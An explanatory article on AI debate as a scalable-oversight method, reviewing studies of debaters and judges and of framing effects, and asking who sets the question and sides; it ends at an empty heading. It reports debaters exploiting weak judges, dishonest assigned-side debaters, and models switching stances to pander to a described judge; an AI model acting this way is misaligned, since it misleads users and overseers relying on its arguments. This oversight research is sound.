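# Who sets the question and picks the two sides when AIs debate for a user

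## What has to be decided before two AIs start to argue?

In AI debate, two AI systems argue for different answers to one question and a judge decides between them. The judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, usually knows less about the subject than the debaters. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem in AI training. Developers train a system partly by having people rate its output, and this method fails once the output is too difficult for the raters to check. A second system rewarded for exposing the first system's mistakes might point the raters to a flaw they would otherwise miss.

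In the original game, both debaters receive a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge picks the debater that said the most useful true thing as the winner, and one debater's gain is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a debater's best way to win is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can, because its opponent will exploit any falsehood. Irving and colleagues treated this as an empirical claim that could be true in some settings and false in others.

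"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two debaters, Alice and Bob, who are asked where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bob because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge hears only the line of argument that decides the choice, not a full list of each place's merits. The opening answers matter because Bob can beat a mediocre destination by naming a better one, which gives Alice a reason to start with the best one there is. The answers are then fixed, so if Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win.

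The hope also has a mathematical version. Suppose the judge is a computer program that can run only fast (polynomial-time) computations. It can settle problems in the class NP by checking one proposed answer. With two perfect debaters, it can settle problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory, which computer scientists believe is much larger. Irving and colleagues offered this only as an analogy for human judges. Like the vacation example, the theorem assumes that somebody has already supplied the question.

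### Training an AI and informing a user

Most research still treats debate as a training method, which was its original purpose. In the 2018 design, the system just gives its answer once training is over, and nobody has to read a debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, study debate as a source of reward labels, "not mainly as human assistance". *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has a weaker model judge a stronger one during training, and warns that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

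A company can also show a debate to an ordinary user who wants to know what to believe. The user is then the judge, and the verdict is whatever they think afterwards. The closest research is *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which two AI advisers argued opposite sides of claims about COVID-19 to people who already had firm views. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), members of the public read debates on obscure scientific topics. Human judges became more accurate in both experiments, though both teams were interested in supervising AI rather than in a product for readers.

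One badly framed question does little damage in training, because a developer uses many questions and can check some of them against known answers. A slant across the whole set would do much more. A user, however, typically reads one debate on one question, and a question about what a city ought to do has no known answer to check against.

### Five choices about cars in a city centre

Suppose a resident wants to form a view on traffic in the city centre and uses a service where two AI systems debate it. Before the debate starts, someone has to write the proposition, the sentence to be debated, and pick the sides, the positions the two systems will defend. The question-setter is whoever does this, and may be a person, a company or a piece of software. The question-setter makes at least five choices.

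Before two AIs can debate cars, cars have to be chosen as the topic. The same resident might have read a debate about bus fares or rents instead, and concluded that those were the city's real problem. Agenda-setting means deciding which questions and options come up for decision, and in what order. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider developed the concept in *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), according to the handbook chapter *E. E. Schattschneider*. He contrasted politics with a college debate, where the opponents agree on the issue beforehand. In politics, according to a passage reproduced on Quotewise, "the definition of the alternatives is the supreme instrument of power". An AI debate looks like a college debate, except that the two debaters may have had no part in agreeing on the issue.

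Someone then has to word the proposition. "The city should ban cars from its centre" and "The city should give its centre back to pedestrians" could describe the same by-law, but the choice between them can produce a framing effect, which is a change in people's or models' answers caused by how a question is worded rather than by new information. Wording can also be ambiguous. "Cars" may or may not include taxis, delivery vans and the car of a resident who cannot walk far, and each debater will interpret the word in whichever way helps its case.

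Choosing the two positions is a separate decision from wording the question. One debater will defend the ban. The other could defend "no ban", which covers every alternative from a charge for driving into the centre to doing nothing, or it could defend "leave the streets as they are". A debater defending "no ban" can bring up the charge, though it might never do so, but if the position is "leave the streets as they are", nobody argues for the charge. The option set is the list of answers that the debate allows to win, and an excluded option is a serious answer that no debater is allowed or assigned to defend. For this resident, the charge may well be an excluded option.

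Someone must also decide which AI defends which answer. In an assigned-side debate, each AI is given an answer to defend. In an open debate, one AI chooses its answer and the other must oppose it. Elasky and colleagues loosen this further by letting a critic either agree or disagree with the answer another AI proposes. The assignment can favour one side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports the effect named in its title, as well as an advantage for whichever debater speaks second. If both AIs already favour pedestrian streets, the one assigned to defend cars will argue less persuasively. A random draw removes deliberate favouritism from the assignment, but it cannot help much if both models lean the same way. Bot Bicker, a small project that its developer presented in *An AI vs AI debate tool to surface strong arguments*, assigned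 sides at random and revealed which model had argued which side only after the user had voted.

The last choice, which is easy to overlook, is what outcome stands if neither side is convincing. Under a rule that a proposition fails unless its defender makes the case, a drawn debate on the ban means cars stay, but the same draw counts against cars if the proposition is "The city should keep its centre open to cars". Without a rule, users by default keep the opinion they arrived with. Irving and colleagues suggested a different approach, in which a debater could argue that the question has no confident answer and would win if the opponent failed to show otherwise.

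### The question as a part of the design

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) presents a formal model that represents several of these choices with symbols. The model separates the debate environment, which the designer generally cannot change, from the design elements, which the designer can. The design elements are the question *q*, the set of legal answers *A(q)*, the language the debaters may use, the arguments open to them at each turn, the stopping rule, the rule that selects a fact for the judge to check, and the payoffs. For instance, a designer may restrict *A(q)* to "yes" and "no".

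In a debate, both debaters see *q* and the state of the world, *w*, and simultaneously pick answers from *A(q)*. They then take turns arguing. After the judge checks a single fact, the debaters receive payoffs that sum to zero. The answer of the debater with the higher payoff becomes the outcome, and a coin toss settles a tie. A function *τ(q, a, w)* measures how far an answer *a* is from the truth about *q*, and its value for the outcome is the error of the debate. Kovařík and Carey also suggest an extension in which the judge can ignore a debate that seems suspicious or uninformative.

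Since the outcome always comes from *A(q)*, the error can never fall below the smallest value of *τ(q, a, w)* among the legal answers, however well both sides argue. For example, if the question is "What should the city do about cars in its centre?" and the only legal answers are "ban them" and "change nothing", perfect debaters will produce the better of those two, even if charging drivers would serve the city best.

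The yes-or-no version has a less obvious defect. Let *q* be "Should the city ban cars from its centre?", and let the true answer be no, again because a charge would work better. A debate that ends in "no" has an error of zero, but the resident may well take that true answer as a reason to leave the streets as they are. The measure doesn't capture this, because *τ* compares the answer with the question as asked. That is a reasonable simplification for a theory of when debate tracks the truth, but a user would want to know about it.

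In a footnote, Kovařík and Carey distinguish the designer of the debate, the person who selects the question and the judge who determines the winner, though one person may fill all three roles. They also suggest treating the set of allowed answers as dependent on the judge. A resident who comes upon a finished debate about cars is only the judge and has no influence over which answers were allowed. The resident sees the result of the designer's and question-selector's choices as a line of text at the top of the page.

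The safeguard in a debate is that each AI gains by exposing the other's weak arguments, but this offers little protection against an unfair question. The debater whom the question favours has no reason to complain about it, and the one it hurts may not be allowed to. Irving and colleagues let both debaters choose their answers, agree with each other, or plead ignorance. Debaters lose all three options when someone else assigns the sides. A user who sees two capable systems disagreeing vigorously can easily take this as a sign that the question was fair.

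Fixing the answers early can help the honest debater win. In a small experiment by Irving and colleagues, two debaters saw a picture of a handwritten digit and revealed six pixels of it to a judging program. The honest debater won 88.9% of the games when the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the dishonest one could change its answer during the game. The dishonest debater chose its own false digit even when it had to commit, so the gain came from the commitment and didn't depend on someone else assigning the answers.

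### Who decides in the services open to the public

Google offers AI debates in Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, a tool that answers questions about documents the user uploads. Android Authority's *NotebookLM can now argue with itself over your notes* (2025) covered the format's launch in September 2025, and McNeal (2026), in *Google is giving you more creative control over Gemini Notebook's video overviews*, still listed the audio feature that includes it among the product's functions in October 2026. According to Google's *Generate Audio Overview in Gemini Notebook*, the user uploads sources, selects "The Debate" and gets a recording of two AI hosts in a formal back-and-forth. The user can also type a prompt to focus the hosts on particular topics. The instructions include no step for writing a proposition or choosing the two sides, so the software has to derive these from the documents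 unless the user puts them in the prompt. Google describes the recordings as designed to reflect the sources objectively. Even if every sentence in a debate met that standard, the hosts could still argue about only one of six proposals in a planning report for a city centre.

Users can also download the recording and share it. Anyone who receives the file hears the arguments without seeing the documents or prompt used to generate them.

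Hard Prompts, a site that stages debates between AI models, sets strict limits on its debaters. Its *Debate Format and Rules* assigns one model to argue for the proposition and one to argue against it, and neither can change its stance, retreat from its position or comment on the format of the debate. The rules do not expressly bar a debater from attacking the wording of the proposition, but they leave little room to call the question a bad one. They also fix the speaking order, with the same model going first in every round, which matters if speaking second is an advantage. The rules do not specify who picks the topics.

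On an MIT Media Lab site, an AI usually sets the question. In July 2026, 19 of the site's 20 latest topics carried the name of the model that had generated them, and each of those 19 came with five or six options. Claude Sonnet 5 generated one about how a municipality should respond to rising water rates.

Other services leave most of these decisions to the user. On duellm, a free site where two language models debate in the browser, the user chooses the topic, the models and the number of rounds, and can instruct each model to argue for, argue against or reason freely. The company Opper runs a larger service, *AI Roundtable*, and says users had asked it over 30,000 questions by July 2026. Wunderlich describes the procedure in *About the AI Roundtable*. The user writes the question, defines the options and picks the models, which may be more than two. The question can be yes-or-no, multiple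 choice or open-ended. Each model first chooses an option independently, and none has to defend a side it did not choose. If the models disagree, each reads the others' votes and reasons and may change its mind. At the end, another model writes a summary.

That freedom can lead to answer options that don't fit the question. In one session, the question was *what is the best way to have multiple llm models to debate an idea?*, but the only possible answers were "Yes" and "No". Four of the five models voted "Yes", reasoning that good methods exist. The fifth, GPT-5.4, voted "No" and explained that neither option answered the question. The summary included the objection, but the result at the top of the page was a supermajority for "Yes".

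## Who wrote the question and the answers in the AI debates tested so far?

Researchers who test AI debate start from questions they can already answer, because they want to count how often the judge picks the right side. As a result, they rarely end up with answer options that don't fit the question. In most experiments, unlike in the original proposal, the judge chooses between one right answer and one wrong answer, and the debaters have no say in either.

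### From chosen answers to assigned ones

Irving and colleagues saw letting debaters choose their own answers as a reason for optimism, because developers are not deliberately training an AI to deceive if no debater has to defend a falsehood.

The digit game in the same paper still assigned the roles of honest debater and liar. The researchers reasoned that if the honest debater could beat any liar, a debater trained to win would learn to be honest. For games between people, they suggested choosing the sides at random, since two human debaters might both tell the truth because they prefer to.

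Irving and colleagues let the liar choose its lie by playing nine games for every picture, one for each wrong digit, and the liar won if any of the nine lies worked. The honest debater therefore faced whichever wrong answer was hardest to beat. In most later experiments, someone other than the liar picked the wrong answer, and how they picked it affects how hard the judge's task is.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that, unlike in the original proposal, one debater argues for an incorrect answer. The team also relaxed a rule that judges should automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. That rule makes sense when debaters choose what to defend, but when sides are assigned, one debater has to defend something false.

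### Exam questions with a random rival answer

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran assigned-side debates on a much larger scale, with AI models as both debaters and judges. They took 128 questions from each of nine existing test sets, which covered reading comprehension, science, mathematics, logic and images. The test sets' creators had written the questions. Where a question came with several options, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues kept the correct one and a randomly chosen wrong one, and told each debater which to defend. When a question has three wrong options, the most tempting one has only a one-in-three chance of being debated.

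Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge may question it. Kenton and colleagues had the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task, but the researchers thought consultancy was probably a weak baseline because its judges hear the case for the right answer only half the time, while debate judges always hear it.

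Debate did less well when compared with letting the judge answer alone. When the debaters could quote an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. On text questions with no hidden article, GPT-3.5 judged better with a debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and both Gemma 7B and the strongest judge, Gemini Pro 1.5 (which was also the debater), did worse. These models are old, and a current one might benefit more from a debate.

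Kenton and colleagues also introduced open debate, in which one debater, called the protagonist, chooses its answer. They reused the existing debates for this. They asked the debater model each question directly, then labelled as protagonist whichever debater had defended the answer the model gave. That answer was right for 88% of the questions with a hidden article, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of the questions with images.

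When the protagonist chose the wrong answer, judges noticed far more often than when a lone consultant did. They did slightly worse than with the consultant when the protagonist was right, presumably because the opponent sometimes persuaded them that it was wrong. Open debate is closer to how people would really use an AI, and it made debate's advantage look narrower.

Even that protection depended on there being only two answers, one of them right, so that an opponent who had to contradict a mistaken protagonist always defended the correct one. Kenton and colleagues suggested a version in which both debaters choose their answers freely and may agree, as in the 2018 proposal, but left it to future work.

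### Debates with human judges

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* took its questions from Check-COVID, a set of claims about the pandemic that experts had checked against journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o screened the claims, and the researchers then reviewed them by hand and kept 121, including one that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. False claims had to be as believable as true ones, and no claim could be vague or tied to a particular date. A reliable source also had to be able to settle each claim, which would rule out one like "Cities should have required masks."

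GPT-4o also matched claims to the survey questions that participants had already answered, so that people judged claims close to opinions they had given before. The researchers gave both debaters, one arguing "true" and the other "false", web pages to cite. They found plenty of material for the true side, but often had to deliberately search unreliable sites for the false side.

The team recruited 68 participants, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debates to 70.1% after them, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. All 68 people judged consultancies, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. This weakens the comparison between debate and consultancy, because the debate judges were a selected group with practice. The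 rise in accuracy after debates is more reliable, since it compares the judges' answers with their own earlier ones.

Carro and colleagues wrote both answers for their October 2026 experiments. They chose ten scientific topics and wrote ten pairs of statements on each. In each pair, they based the true statement on a reliable source and gave the false one a similar length and level of detail. For example, one debater argued that the Joint European Torus, a fusion reactor, had set a record for sustained fusion energy, and the other argued that it had never produced any plasma. No expert in the subjects checked the statements.

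Some pairs are less distinct than this. In one, both statements include the claim that COVID-19 disrupted attempts to photograph black holes in 2020, but the false one adds that research stopped altogether, partly for lack of progress. A debater assigned the false statement could defend only the shared claim. Carro and colleagues expected this problem because developers train models to be truthful, so two models might drift towards the same position in different words. They therefore required each debater to argue in line with a broader belief behind its statement, such as the belief that nobody can photograph a black hole. This rule keeps the two sides apart in the experiment, but in a debate for a user, it might be most useful for the two AIs to drift towards the same position.

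The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. When one person judged a pair of statements before and after reading one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate group may have been unlucky with its first guesses, since judges in the other four conditions started at about 51% on statements from the same pool. People who guess badly and then guess again will drift back towards 50% without learning anything, which could explain part of the rise, though not the part above 50%.

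Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used detective stories with known solutions and always asked who committed the crime. One debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers had found most suspicious. The researchers chose that suspect because they wanted the most tempting wrong answer. They then rewrote one side's arguments to exploit a weakness in human judgment, for instance by adding jargon, padding or logical fallacies.

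Each of 369 participants judged one debate. The rewriting moved their verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, whether that side was right or wrong. A typical rhetorical trick would probably have a smaller effect, since the researchers kept only rewritten debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges.

### Questions without a right answer

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, an earlier paper by largely the same team as Carro and colleagues, used questions that have no agreed answer. The team collected 300 moral dilemmas and contentious questions from existing sets, such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each question came with two stances. The team then discarded the 155 questions on which at least one of four AI models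 changed its stance when the question was reworded, which left 145.

Before some of the debates, one model chose which stance to defend, and its opponent got the other. The researchers gave the choosing model a description of the judge, written so that the judge would probably disagree with the model's own view. The models frequently switched to the stance that would suit the described judge, but rarely switched when they had no description. The actual judge, the AI model Claude 3.5 Haiku, did not have the described personality, because the researchers had told it to be objective.

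When the two stances are preset, pandering of this kind only changes which AI defends which side, and the user still hears both. It would matter more if the AIs could choose any answer, because a position the user dislikes might then go undefended. A service that lets its debaters pick the sides might therefore want to tell them nothing about the user.

The researchers could measure who won but not accuracy. For a given question and pair of stances, the judge picked the same stance in about 85% of the repeated debates, even though the models and the sides they defended changed. The researchers took this as a sign that the judge's prior views explained much of the result. With the question and stances fixed, changing the debaters made little difference to this judge's decisions, though a human judge might be easier to persuade.

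### Disagreements between the models' own answers

Two designs from 2026 let the models produce the answers. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI models answer difficult exam questions independently, so neither model had to defend an answer it had not given. The researchers kept only the questions on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right, which gave them 620 cases.

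They then compared two ways of continuing. In a debate, each model had to stick to its answer. In disagreement resolution, the models worked together at each turn to find the crux, the specific premise or step on which they differed, and each then kept its own answer or adopted the other's. The exchange ended when they agreed or after five turns. A weaker model read it and gave a final answer.

The judges were right in 62.1% of cases after disagreement resolution and 49.2% after debate. Choosing between the two models' answers at random would have scored 50%. Judges were right in 57.0% of cases when they read two separate arguments by models that never responded to each other. The advantage of disagreement resolution was largest for weak judges. In a further test with one pair of models, stronger judges did slightly better with debate.

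The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer in all but two of 607 cases. In practice, the two models decided the answer. Jiang and colleagues call it an agreement trap when both models settle on the wrong answer. A user would have little chance of noticing one, because the disagreement that might have warned them is gone.

In the proposer-critic debates that Elasky and colleagues ran, the debaters discuss only one answer. A proposer writes its own solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle, a critic says whether it agrees, and a weaker AI judge rules the solution correct or incorrect. The solution may well be wrong, since the proposing models solved only about 60% to 74% of the tasks when asked directly. The judge can still reach the right verdict by rejecting a wrong solution.

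Adding a critic to challenge the proposer improved the verdicts in three of the five pairings of models, where judges accepted fewer wrong solutions. It had no clear effect in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and when the judge checked its objections instead of just summarising them. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

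### What a guaranteed right answer does for the judge

The table shows who made each choice and whether the judge could count on a right answer.

| Debate | Who wrote the question | Who chose the answers | Who assigned the sides | Was one answer sure to be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, proposal | Not specified | The debaters | The debaters | No |
| Irving and colleagues, digit game | The researchers | The picture's true label, plus a lie of the liar's choice | The researchers | Yes |
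| Kenton and colleagues, assigned sides | Authors of existing test sets | The test set's correct option, plus a wrong one | The researchers | Yes |
| Kenton and colleagues, open debate | Authors of existing test sets | As above | One debater's preference, reconstructed afterwards | Yes |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Authors of Check-COVID; GPT-4o and the researchers made the selection | The format: "true" or "false" | The researchers | Yes |
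| Carro and colleagues | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers | Yes, if the researchers got their facts right |
| Liu and colleagues | The researchers, using existing detective stories | The researchers | The researchers | Yes |
| *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* | Authors of existing question sets, with some rewording | Two preset stances | One debater in some debates, the researchers in others | No |
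| Jiang and colleagues | Authors of expert exams | Two AI models | The models | Yes, because the researchers removed the other cases |
| Elasky and colleagues | Authors of coding and puzzle tests | One AI model | The critic chose to agree or disagree | Not the proposed solution, but "correct" or "incorrect" always was |

Every experiment here that measured accuracy included a right answer among the judge's options. When exactly one of two answers is right, a fatal flaw in one proves the other. A judge who starts out undecided and learns that one is wrong goes from 50% to 100% confidence in the other. But if the judge thinks each answer has a 25% chance of being right, and that there is a 50% chance neither is, ruling one out raises the other only from 25% to 33%. A user who treats the flaw as proof in that case will end up much too confident.

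A participant in the detective study could name the culprit by ruling out the innocent suspect, without following any of the case against the culprit. The resident reading about cars in the city centre can't decide by elimination, because charging drivers might be better than either banning cars or leaving the streets as they are.

The experiments used different methods to ensure that one side was right, and a company could copy some more easily than others. A claim and its denial are contradictories, so exactly one is true as long as the claim has a clear meaning and a factual answer. A debate between them therefore has one right side, even if nobody knows in advance which it is. The pairs that Carro and colleagues wrote are mostly contraries, which cannot both be true but can both be false. For those, only the researchers' own fact-checking ensured that one side was right. A company that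 lets an AI write two opposing positions on whatever a user asks will usually get contraries that nobody has checked.

The gains in these experiments therefore don't show whether debate helps when the question-setter gives no such guarantee. The proposer-critic results are the most encouraging, because many of the proposed solutions were wrong and the critic helped some judges reject them. But those judges could answer "incorrect", which a user choosing between two fixed positions cannot do. A program also either passes its tests or fails them, while no test of that kind exists for traffic policy.

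Carro and colleagues explain that researchers stay with factual questions because politically divisive ones often have no accepted answer to score people's opinions against, though people hold stronger opinions on them. An experiment on a divisive question could show that a debate changed people's minds without showing that it improved their judgment. Carro and colleagues plan to study such questions separately, using other measures such as bias and fairness.

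### Has anyone varied the question itself?

Researchers could measure a question-setter's influence directly by having AIs debate one issue under several propositions, randomly assigning each participant to one of them, and comparing what people believe afterwards. A limited search found no study that does this with human judges, though one may exist. Liu and colleagues come closest. They compared different versions of the same debate, but they changed how one side argued and kept the question and the two suspects the same.

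Their materials would suit a simple version of the missing experiment. The researchers could keep the story and the culprit the same and change which innocent suspect the second debater accused. If participants found the culprit more often when that suspect was an unlikely one, the difference would measure how much the choice of the second answer matters. For the resident's question, one group could read a debate between a ban and leaving the streets as they are, while another read a debate between a ban and a charge. Both groups would then say which of the three policies they prefer.

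## How far does the wording move people who then hear both sides?

No experiment has varied the proposition of an AI debate, so the best evidence on wording comes from surveys and studies of political messages. Researchers in those fields use "framing" for at least three things: describing the same outcome in two ways, stressing one consideration over others, and wording the question itself. The distinction matters because an opposing debater can undo some of these effects more easily than others.

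### From a disease problem to speeches against democracy

Equivalence framing means describing one outcome in two ways that are logically the same, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% death rate. In the best-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked 152 students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. The students chose between two programmes. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The first programme was chosen by 72% of the students. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described by the number of deaths, with 400 people dying under the first. Only 22% of this group chose the first programme.

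Critics have questioned whether the two descriptions are equivalent, since a reader could take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. David Mandel, in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?* (2014), found that the effect disappeared when the wording was "exactly 200". But Chick, Reyna and Corbin, in *Framing Effects Are Robust to Linguistic Disambiguation* (2016), found that the effect persisted after this kind of clarification.

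Another explanation is that the choice of words carries information. In *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, Sahn, Stoker and Lerman give the example of sports analysts, who tend to talk about a team's wins when it is playing well and its losses when it is playing badly. A listener who hears about the losses can reasonably infer that the season is going badly. Similarly, a user who sees a proposition about banning cars might assume that somebody had a reason to ask about it. If software generated the proposition, there may have been no such reason.

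Sahn and colleagues also ran their own experiments, on a representative sample of US adults and on real issues such as drinking water. Some people read what percentage of Americans had unsafe water, and others read what percentage had safe water. The negative version made people more worried and angrier, and more likely to think the problem deserved government attention. Other groups read about a policy described either as reducing bad outcomes or as increasing good ones, and their support for it was the same either way. Debate propositions are usually about policies, so that result is reassuring, but a negative description of the traffic could still make a debate about cars seem more urgent than one about rents.

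Emphasis framing draws attention to one consideration and leaves others in the background, as debaters routinely do when addressing a judge. The two versions of a question therefore no longer contain the same information. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people whether a hate group should be free to hold a rally. According to a review by Chong and Druckman, *Framing Theory* (2007), 85% were in favour when the question opened with the importance of free speech, and 45% when it opened with the risk of violence. This gap doesn't require a logical error, since both considerations are relevant and people may give more weight to the one they have just read.

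In the third type of experiment, the researcher changes the sentence that people have to accept or reject. In *Experiments in Wording Questions* (1941), Donald Rugg asked half of a sample whether the United States should forbid public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should allow them. *Positive vs. Negative* (Holleman, Kamoen and colleagues, 2016) reports that 54% of the first group would forbid the speeches and 75% of the second would not allow them. So at least about a fifth of the public would have answered "no" to both questions, even though not allowing something seems to amount to forbidding it.

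Schuman and Presser repeated the question in the 1970s, as they describe in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981). By then far fewer Americans wanted to restrict such speeches, but the two wordings still produced a large gap. The gap was much smaller for questions about X-rated films and cigarette advertising. Schuman and Presser suggested that "forbid" sounds harsher than "not allow", while "allow" can sound like encouragement. Later studies were just as mixed, and a few found the reverse effect. But according to Holleman and colleagues, a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, confirmed the pattern across political yes-or-no questions in general.

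*Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein, Ratliff and colleagues, 2014) repeated 13 psychological experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Ten of the effects replicated consistently, including those of the disease problem and Rugg's question, though the disease problem's effect was only about half its original size.

### Ban or allow polluting cars in Utrecht

People have little reason to think hard about a survey, but users of voting advice applications have more. These online tools ask people how far they agree with a series of policy statements and then show which political party comes closest to their answers. In many European countries, 10% to 40% of the electorate uses one in the weeks before an election. These applications are the closest large-scale equivalent of a debate for users, because people choose to use them, read propositions that somebody else wrote, and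 often use them to work out what they think. The main difference is that most users respond without reading any arguments.

Holleman and colleagues ran a field experiment on one of these applications, Kieskompas, before the 2014 council elections in the Dutch city of Utrecht. They varied the wording of 16 of its 30 statements and showed visitors one version or another at random. Six of these statements used opposing verbs. For example, some users read that the most polluting cars "should be allowed" in the city centre, and others read that they "should be banned". The other ten were polarity pairs, which put the same proposal once in a positive form and once with a "not" or "none". The analysis covered 31,112 visitors.

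The average effects were small. With opposing verbs, answers on a five-point scale were 0.05 points more favourable to the thing in question under the negative wording, equivalent to one user in 20 moving one step. People were slightly more willing to reject a ban than to agree to allow something. For the polarity pairs, the difference was about 0.02 points.

With opposing verbs, the wording had the most effect on the least politically sophisticated users, who have the most to gain from the tool. Holleman and colleagues scored sophistication by combining users' education with their interest in politics. The standardised effect, which is the difference between two averages divided by a measure of spread, was 0.39 for the least sophisticated users and 0.06 for the most sophisticated. The researchers divided by how much the statements differed in popularity, not by how much people differed in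 their opinions, so 0.39 is only about 0.15 points on the five-point scale.

Effects also seem to vary between statements. Holleman and colleagues estimate that for 80% of statements with opposing verbs, the effect lies between 0.59 points in the unexpected direction and 0.69 in the expected one. This range is only a rough guide, because their statistical model does not include a separate wording effect for each statement. If it is even roughly right, the wording of a single proposition could have a larger effect than the small average suggests, since opposite effects may partly cancel out across the 16 statements.

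The question-setter also could not easily predict which way a word would shift opinion. "Ban" may be too harsh for most things, but perhaps not for polluting cars, which many people already dislike. The wording still had an effect even though every political party in the city had approved the alternative versions before the experiment began.

Holleman and colleagues offer two reasons why they found smaller effects than most surveys do. Their users were probably more motivated, and they chose from five answers, whereas earlier experiments had found larger forbid/allow gaps with a plain yes or no. Users of a debate service are probably motivated in much the same way as Kieskompas users, but a debate that ends with a vote for one side or the other is closer in format to the experiments with larger gaps.

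In *Voting wiser*, Van de Pol (2016) also tested emphasis framing on the same visitors, varying only the heading above each of 17 statements. For example, a statement about raising parking charges appeared under "Nature and environment" for some users and under "Mobility" for others. The headings associated with right-wing parties moved answers to the right by an average of 0.01 points on the five-point scale.

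Taken individually, five of the 17 statements showed a statistically significant effect, where chance alone would produce about one. The largest effect was 0.085 points, equivalent to one user in 12 moving by one step. More people agreed that the city should spend extra money on children's language difficulties when the statement appeared under "Culture & Education" than under "Finances". The second largest effect was in the opposite of the expected direction, with people more willing to let the city demolish social housing in deprived neighbourhoods under "Social policy" than under "Safety". Headings would therefore be a weak and not very reliable way for a company to steer users.

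Van de Pol found that the frame modestly moved users in its direction, whether they were very interested in politics or less so. When Holleman and colleagues tested the two parts of their sophistication score separately, only education made a statistically significant difference, so their results may not conflict with Van de Pol's. Someone who follows the news closely might therefore be as open to a slanted proposition as anyone else.

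Van de Pol argues that if one or two words in a heading have a measurable effect, the wording of the statements must have a larger one. The results from the same users fit this, though 0.05 points is still small. Because any short statement frames the issue in some way, van de Pol recommends that these applications show arguments for and against each statement. An AI debate provides something similar, but the Utrecht experiments did not test whether arguments would reduce the effect.

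### Does an opponent cancel the frame?

One reply to worries about wording is that a debate has two sides, so one side's framing should offset the other's. Sniderman and Theriault made a similar objection to earlier framing research, in which participants usually saw a single frame, whereas political opponents compete over how to describe an issue. Their experiments therefore included people who received both frames. On the hate group's rally, these people heard about both free speech and the risk of violence. Another question was about government help for the poor, with one frame presenting it as a chance for people to get ahead and the other as a cause of higher taxes.

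People who heard only one frame moved towards the position it favoured, sometimes against their own principles. For instance, people who valued equality became less likely to support help for the poor when they heard only about taxes. People who heard both frames more often took the position that matched their general values. Better-informed people did this more than others, whichever frames they heard.

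Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, tested whether competition also reduces the effect of equivalence frames, using the disease problem and others like it. Some participants read one description and then a restatement in the opposite terms, so those who had read about lives saved also read about deaths. Others discussed the problem in small groups before they answered. The restatement greatly reduced the framing effect and often eliminated it, and so did discussion in groups that mixed people who had read different versions. Discussion among people who had all read the same version reduced it less, especially for participants without relevant expertise.

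Framing can still move people who hear both sides if one side's frame is stronger. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Chong and Druckman first had people rate how convincing various frames were. In an experiment on a plan to limit urban growth, the strong frame for the plan was protecting open space, and the strong frame against it was the economic cost. A weaker frame for the plan was that denser neighbourhoods would create a sense of community. When people saw strong frames from both sides, the effects roughly cancelled and opinion stayed in the middle. When they saw a strong frame on one side and a weak one on the other, opinion moved towards the strong one, and repeating the weak one made little difference.

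In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when competing messages came days or weeks apart, most people gave too much weight to the latest one because the influence of the earlier one had faded.

Framing has less effect when people encounter competing frames. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, pooled 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes. The effects were small in the more realistic studies with competing frames, and effects on behaviour were negligible.

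An AI debate has several of the features that make competition between frames effective. The user hears both sides in one sitting, usually with equal space, and each debater wins by finding the strongest frame. If the debater for a car ban talks only about clean air, its opponent has an incentive to bring up deliveries and residents who cannot walk far. Debate users are therefore probably better protected against one-sided emphasis than users of a voting advice application, who see only a heading and a sentence.

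### Two cases under one proposition

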